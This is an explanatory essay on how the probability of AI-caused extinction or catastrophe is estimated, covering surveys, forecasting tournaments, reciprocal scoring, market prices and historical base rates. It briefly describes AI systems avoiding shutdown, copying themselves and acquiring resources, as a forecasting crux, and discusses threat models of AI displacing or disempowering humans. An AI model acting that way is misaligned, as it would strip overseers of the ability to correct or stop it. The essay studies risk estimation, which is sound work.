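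Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, but the missing conferences do limit whom the survey represents. The survey also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the surveyed venues.

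### Asking other groups

People who have chosen to work on the danger give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

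These figures are not strictly estimates of AI risk, because the question did not specify a cause. Attendees also understood disempowerment differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that such disempowerment might not make the future bad.

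People rarely devote a career to a danger they consider negligible, so the high median in this group partly reflects who chose to join it. Its members have also studied the arguments more than most AI researchers have. Selection and knowledge would both produce high estimates, so a survey can't separate their effects.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard University, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before he spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. These estimates were higher than those of the researchers surveyed in 2023, a difference the study attributes largely to who chose to attend. It also mentions progress in AI since then and changes to the question, which offered probability bands instead of a blank space and referred to "unimpeded" development.

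Other groups of researchers have given lower answers. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning authors, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Portfolio reports that when another survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers describe their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. A researcher who named something else could still give extinction a 10% chance, because their main concern might be something much more likely.

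### The Delphi study

In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. It expected five to remain above 10% if people adopted cost-effective safeguards.

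"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Harm that meets these thresholds can be recoverable. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold, and the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people. An irreversible outcome would also qualify, but the definition does not separate it from far milder disasters. The panel's figures are therefore relevant to how often AI might cause serious damage, but provide very little evidence about the chance that humanity could not recover.

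Nor can a reader add the 18 probabilities together. A single cyberattack might count under weapons, false information and dangerous capabilities at once.

### Figures from individuals

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (about 2030). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade (by about 2036) above 10%. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Hubinger also said "the risk from present models is low".

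In *The precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following hundred years. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, the chance in any decade would be about 1%, roughly a tenth of Hubinger's minimum. Ord's definition of catastrophe is also broader, since it includes catastrophes that people survive.

Other estimates publicised that month had different conditions again:

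- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put human extinction at about 50%, with no date in the statement quoted by Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, on the assumption that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.
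- Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and the report's summary of his warning gives no number.

Grey and Segerie's list of public estimates runs from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Averaging such estimates would combine figures for different events and dates, based on different assumptions. The estimates also come from people who chose to speak, or whom journalists chose to quote. Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that its interviewees are not representative.

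### Belief and probability

Closer agreement among researchers would not necessarily mean better estimates. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 large language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to one another may converge for similar reasons.

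A survey measures the distribution of beliefs among the people who answer it. The AI Impacts series shows that many researchers with no special interest in the subject take the danger seriously, and that they disagree widely about its size. With 1,321 answers and the spread that Kauk reports, the 2023 mean of 16.2% has a sampling margin of about ±1.2 percentage points. This margin measures uncertainty about the average belief of researchers who reply to such surveys. Ten times as many replies would reduce it to 0.4 points, but each reply would still be a guess about something that has never happened.

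## Forecasting tournaments, panels and market prices

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which surveys usually do not, and give participants time to research and debate each question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have used tournaments on subjects such as elections and economic output to identify superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. Forecasts of extinction are harder to reward, because the outcome may not be known for decades, and nobody would be left to reward if extinction happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) therefore proposed also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements.

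### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. In four stages, they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, and revised their numbers and written reasons. The organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and produce estimates that both groups could accept.

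Rose Hadshar, in an analysis written with the institute, gives these median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
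| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither question covers permanent disempowerment, so the figures cover fewer outcomes than those from the AI Impacts surveys. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough value for P(E given C), the chance that a catastrophe ends irreversibly. It is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The two groups therefore disagreed more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether people would survive one.

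Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that four months of discussion did little to close the gap between the groups, and that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general.

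Some participants blamed the format. One wrote in a comment on the announcement that he had waited more than a week for replies from about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they answered. Others pointed to who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure is the median forecast of only 29 AI experts, who chose to enter an unusual contest and may not be typical of their field.

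Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggest a psychological explanation. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where no result would embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits biased reasoning, but it would also appear if the worried group had correctly seen a danger that lay mostly after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 short-range questions.

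After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, without specifying a cause of extinction. The median answer among the 78 superforecasters who responded was 1%, whereas the same people had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The change in wording could account for this difference, because the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes had already been 1% in the main tournament. The experts' answer rose from 2% to 6%, but the same change in wording affects that comparison.

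### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The tournament's method for questions beyond 2030 is called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend running it as follows:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each person researches the question and submits a forecast.
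3. The organisers find the median forecast of each team.
4. They pay each person more the closer that person's forecast is to the other team's median, using the squared distance between the two.

If the other team's median is 2%, a forecaster who submitted 3% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who submitted 10% has a squared error of 0.0064. Forecasters can be paid based on these errors before 2100.

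The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to work hard. If the other team studies the evidence carefully, the best way to guess its answer is to study the same evidence. The truth then becomes a focal point, an answer people can converge on without talking to one another.

But forecasters could also converge on other focal points. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these answers, none of them has a reason to switch, because anyone who did would lose the prize. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know at least one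 person will, that the prize makes the effort worthwhile, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

Karger and colleagues also discuss how the method could fail. Friends on opposite teams might agree on a number in advance, though anonymity makes this harder. A forecaster might ignore a useful fact because she thinks the other team hasn't found it. Large teams reduce this problem: if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A forecaster might also think the others are biased and report what she expects them to say instead of what she believes. To address this, they propose recruiting forecasters with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased.

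In June 2021, researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast outcomes such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases later that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the accuracy group did slightly but significantly better than the matching group.

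This is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes less than a month away. In the 2022 tournament, the people whose forecasts were the target for questions about 2100 had no such check, and few had a track record on new technology or on events decades away.

Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that everyone shares. The model in *Reciprocal Scoring* treats each forecaster's information as an independent draw centred on the truth, so errors cancel out when there are many forecasters. Suppose instead that the true risk is 10%, but nearly everyone has read the same survey and adjusts only a little from its figure of 2%. Both medians will be close to 2%, forecasters who submit 2% will win the prizes, and a forecaster who has worked out that the risk is 10%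 will lose money by reporting it.

The tournament partly avoided this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts as well as their predictions of other people's. A dissenter could give 10% as their own forecast and 2% as their prediction of everyone else's. But participants earn a better score by knowing other people's opinions, and being careless about their own forecast for 2100 doesn't lower that score.

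Tournament participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning those who better predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. If skill at predicting people carries over to predicting the distant future, these lower figures should get more weight. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, which alone could explain their advantage.

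### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure.

In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the researchers asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". They first gave ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

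The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't separate the effect of using odds from the effect of the examples. A percentage scale may lead people to think mainly of whole numbers from 1 to 99, while reading about lightning and presidents may lead them to think of odds in the millions. It isn't clear that either answer reflects what respondents believed. At the new median, AI-caused extinction is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president, and few people could explain why they chose a probability of that size rather than one a thousand times larger.

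Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed, since many experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters use probabilities constantly. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups. The effect could still be very large. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate would be about 1 in 260,000.

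Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures may be too high or too low. He still thinks it useful to record the figures, because people who debate policy rely on some estimate of the risk whether or not they state it.

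### Looking for questions that would change minds

Since discussion had not brought the two sides together, the Forecasting Research Institute next tried to find out what evidence would. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, talked online and by video, and summarised each other's arguments well. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason their estimates had changed.

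The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this. If it happened, they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

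That is a tenfold increase, but the sceptics did not expect to make it. To be consistent, someone with these beliefs must lower her estimate slightly, to 0.091%, if the finding does not appear. Her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, then average to the 0.1% she started with. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% also cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to any finding that would raise her estimate to 1%, because the risk from that possibility alone would exceed 0.1%.

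Even a positive finding would leave the sceptics at 1%, far below the concerned group. The institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030.

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics started from the observation that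 the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived and was more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related project, aimed to find better cruxes. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. They diagrammed the answers as conditional trees, which branch at each event and show how the probability of extinction differs between the branches. They also turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how they would update if it did or did not happen.

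They ranked the questions by value of information, which combines the size of an update with the probability of having to make it. An event therefore scores low if it would barely change the forecast, or if it almost certainly won't happen. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible value. The highest-ranked question, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would respond ineffectively. The second, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take certain freedoms from large numbers of people by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The third, at 1.68%, was about revenue from AI.

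On average, the questions with answers due by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, the best of which scored 0.28%. However, this ranking comes from eight relatively sceptical people who made difficult forecasts very quickly. The study's experts were more interested in whether developers could make AI systems pursue the intended goals, so the same questions might not settle the matter for both groups.

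### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly, in what it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered for two versions of the near future. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

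| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A forecaster who accepted both figures for 2100 and thought the two futures were equally likely, and the only two possible, would put the overall risk at 6%. One who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put it at 2.8%. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts estimated a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe without assuming any speed of progress. The two groups had different members, so the figures do not show that experts have become less worried.

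The difference between 2% and 10% is not necessarily the amount of risk that faster progress would cause. *Reciprocal Scoring* illustrates the problem with masks in a pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths if a government orders people to wear masks, simply because governments give such orders when an outbreak is bad. Rapid AI progress may likewise be more probable where companies are racing and regulators are weak, and those conditions would add risk of their own. The respondents did, however, give one reason why faster progress would itself add risk: it leaves institutions less time to adapt.

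The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some respondents doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

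The catastrophe question counts deaths but not permanent disempowerment. The wave's closest question to disempowerment was about authoritarianism. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, under rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute did not report how likely experts thought those countries were to recover.

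### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves, at much lower cost than a panel of people. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses them to estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters ranging from a loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, reported that the AI estimates for the largest disaster were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The AI estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%, more than twice the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 3.85%.

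The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the best of these systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Estimates of catastrophe also depend on conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster is if governments restrict AI. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted expect gradual improvement, but still rank the systems below top superforecasters on conditional questions. They would not guess whether the systems are better at these questions than an average intelligent person.

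Questions about cause and effect are harder still to check, since nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it out many times to see how often each result occurs. The tests will show whether the systems can tell causes from coincidences in a game, but not how well they would do so in the real world.

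Both human and AI forecasters have found AI progress unusually hard to predict and have repeatedly underestimated it. For example, Astral Codex Ten mentions a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust a little, which may work badly in a field where progress keeps exceeding precedent. They may also have made one large mistake about the pace of progress that shows up in many related questions. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem because, according to the institute's researchers, the forecaster then raises all its AI-related estimates without working through the consequences.

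AI forecasters may also have learned from the surveys and tournaments whose results they appear to confirm, so agreement between the Automatic AI Risks Outlook and the expert panel is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups who had never read each other's work. Kauk raised the same doubt about language models' answers to the AI Impacts question.

### What a market can and cannot price

In a prediction market, traders stake their own money on contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price serves as a rough probability, so a price of 30 cents for a contract on a candidate's victory implies about a 30% chance.

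Market prices are not a usable estimate of the probability of extinction. A "yes" contract on human extinction by 2100 pays only when its owner is dead, so it is worth nothing to hold, however likely extinction is. A "no" contract pays the survivors, but only after about 74 years. Someone who was certain that humanity would survive, and who could earn 2% a year elsewhere, would pay only 23 cents for a dollar in 2100. Treating that price as a probability would imply a 77% chance of extinction. In practice there would be no trade, because the two sides together would offer 23 cents for a pair of contracts that costs a dollar to back. The exchange could pay interest on the stakes, but that would help only the buyer of "no". Speculators might still buy "yes" contracts in the hope of selling them later to more frightened people, and the price would then reflect how frightened they expect others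 to become.

A loan is closer to a workable bet, because the borrower gets the money first and has to repay it only if someone survives to be repaid. Economists, including Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, and Andrews and Farboodi, have therefore used interest rates and bond yields as evidence of what investors expect from AI.

Suppose a lender wants a return of 2% a year and cares about money only while alive. If everyone has a probability h of dying in an AI catastrophe each year, the interest rate r has to satisfy

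(1 − h) × (1 + r) = 1.02.

With h at 1%, r is about 3.03%, so the danger adds roughly one percentage point. If investors believed and acted on Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, ten-year interest rates after inflation should be at least a percentage point higher than they would otherwise be.

Smaller or more distant risks would barely affect interest rates. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining years, would add about 0.04 percentage points, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005. Yields often move by more than that in a day. Interest rates could therefore help test whether investors expect extinction soon, but could not settle the disagreement between the tournament's two groups.

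High interest rates might also mean that investors expect either a boom or a disaster. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up just as fear of extinction does. In a simple textbook model, one extra percentage point of expected annual growth in consumption raises the interest rate by about as much as a 1% annual chance of extinction. Low rates are evidence that neither expectation is widespread, provided that nothing else is holding rates down. For example, people who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would lower rates. The prospect of a comfortable but permanent loss of human control might not affect rates at all, as long as bondholders still expected to be paid.

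## Base rates and the record of human survival

A forecaster calculates a base rate by dividing the number of times an outcome has occurred by the number of cases, or by the number of years in which it could have occurred. The result depends on which cases the forecaster counts, and the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project started from different cases.

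### Catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events ten times as deadly seem to be about a tenth as common, so he estimates a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10%, or about 5% over 25 years.

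All 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines. None of the many technologies invented over the same period caused a catastrophe on this scale, so AI looks fairly safe if it belongs with other new technologies. But Steinhardt thinks AI has more in common with the causes of past catastrophes than most inventions do. It can copy itself, as a pathogen does, it adapts quickly to new data, and AI systems could coordinate in groups, as people do in wars. He expects AI to add another 10 percentage points to the 5%, though this is his own judgement and doesn't come from the historical count. Humanity recovered from all 11 events, so the count is a base rate for recoverable catastrophes.

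Counting catastrophes per year may be the wrong way to calculate a base rate. World economic output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years, so if catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, they should be far more frequent now than in earlier centuries. Steinhardt doubts that they keep pace, and his data show an unusually calm period since about 1960, but he has not analysed the question in detail.

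### Reference classes for advanced AI

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected classes that might fit superhuman AGI more closely. Depending on which classes he used and how he combined them, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. He calls the exercise rough and offers the numbers only as a starting point. These are his figures for a fifty-year period, with averages that give more weight to the measures he finds more informative:

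| Reference class | What he measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
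| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Using intelligent species as the reference class assumes that AI would relate to people as people relate to other animals. If intelligence tends to make a species gather resources at others' expense, the history of animals should show this too. About half of all megafauna species (the largest land animals) died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a base rate of 50%. But the same extinctions give a lower rate if more species count as intelligent. Humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that drove a species extinct, so averaging over all eight gives 6.25%. Averaging over some 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

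People may also be harder to wipe out than mammoths were. Steinhardt's review of the extinctions found them most severe among large mammals and least severe in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Predators rarely eliminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans could eliminate theirs because they had other things to eat. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but it would lose that reason if it could run the stations itself. Freitas-Groff adds that his estimate could be too high because people design AI. But he leans slightly towards thinking it is too low, since an AI's absolute level of intelligence might matter as well as its lead over humans.

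Putting AI in the class of known threats assumes only that people have plausibly said it could end humanity. The average for this class is over a thousand times lower than the average for the species class. It may be too low for AI, because an AI might respond to attempts to stop it, which an asteroid can't do. It may also be too high, because the argument that AI could end humanity is more speculative than the argument that an asteroid could.

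Past inventions may seem the most natural reference class, and none has caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the danger is also zero, Freitas-Groff starts with an assumed distribution of possible extinction rates and updates it on the record. With his distribution, n threatening inventions and no extinctions give an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1), which is 4.5% for 10 inventions and 0.5% for 100. Another standard choice, which treats all rates as equally likely at the outset, gives 1/(n + 2), or 8.3% and 1% for the same numbers of inventions. The estimate therefore depends on the starting distribution and on how many past inventions the forecaster thinks would have seemed threatening.

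Freitas-Groff also estimates the share of humanity's present resources that AGI might control, averaging about 16% to 26%. He suggests that the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie somewhere between his ranges for extinction and control. But the control range is a share of resources rather than a probability, and the certainty that AI will control 20% of resources is very different from a 20% chance that it will control everything. A large share also doesn't imply that people have lost control. Governments and corporations, one of his comparisons, hold a large share of the world's wealth, and people still run them.

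Forecasters who use the same method can still get very different answers. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

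Critics call such disputes "reference-class tennis", because each side can always counter the other's reference class with a different one. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a high or low estimate depends on. In his collection, most classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%, and the more closely AI resembles humans arriving among other animals, the more a forecaster should worry.

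### What survival rules out

Humanity's own past offers another kind of base rate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has identified. They assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year, which makes the probability of surviving for t years

P(survival) = e^(−μt).

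At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about two in a billion. Since *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long, the true rate is almost certainly lower. To find the rate at which survival would have had a 10% chance, set e^(−200,000μ) equal to 0.1. The answer is about 1 in 87,000 a year. Older fossils, or the record of the whole genus *Homo*, give tighter limits:

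| Record | Length in years | Yearly risk that gives survival a 10% chance | Yearly risk that gives survival a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A 10% chance of survival at some extinction rate does not mean that the true rate has a 90% chance of being lower. Someone with strong independent evidence of a high rate could reasonably conclude that humanity had been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore looked for such evidence and found little. Mammals typically suffer fewer than two extinctions per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years. By one estimate,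 supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years, which is more often than once every 87,000 years, but most such eruptions probably don't threaten extinction. People in South Africa continued to thrive after the enormous Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.11% per century. Ord, who helped derive that limit, puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over a century at 10%, almost 90 times as high. The two figures are compatible because the limit covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history, such as volcanoes, and advanced AI is a new hazard.

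The same formula shows that a short record of survival can rule out little. With a yearly extinction risk of about 21%, people would still have a 10% chance of surviving ten years of a new hazard. They would have the same chance of surviving the roughly 80 years since the invention of nuclear weapons if the yearly risk were nearly 3%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if even one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis would imply an extinction risk in 1962 more than four times their loosest limit of 1 in 14,000.

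The record of human survival is still partly useful for natural hazards that modern life has made worse. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using the tightest limit on that risk. The record can't be used this way for AI, because ancient humans faced no risk from it.

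### The anthropic shadow

Even for natural hazards, the record may be misleading because only survivors can examine it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect makes people underestimate the frequency of events that could have killed their ancestors.

Suppose a catastrophic eruption has probability P in some period, and that if it happens, people survive with probability Q. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, 500 out of 1,000 similar planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. They also survive on the 500 planets without one. Survivors therefore live on 550 planets, and find an eruption in the record on only 50 of them, about 9%. In general, the fraction of survivors who find one is

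PQ / (PQ + 1 − P).

Here, the true probability is 5.5 times the 9% that survivors would see. When Q is 0.1, this ratio approaches ten as the event becomes rarer, and it grows without limit as Q falls towards zero. If an event always kills everybody, survivors will never find one in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for such events.

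The problem is greatest when the estimate depends mainly on traces left on Earth, as it does for supervolcanoes. Astronomers can count asteroids directly and observe exploding stars in other galaxies, and that evidence does not depend on whether Earth was lucky. Ćirković and colleagues point out that ancient history is usually of little help with human-made hazards.

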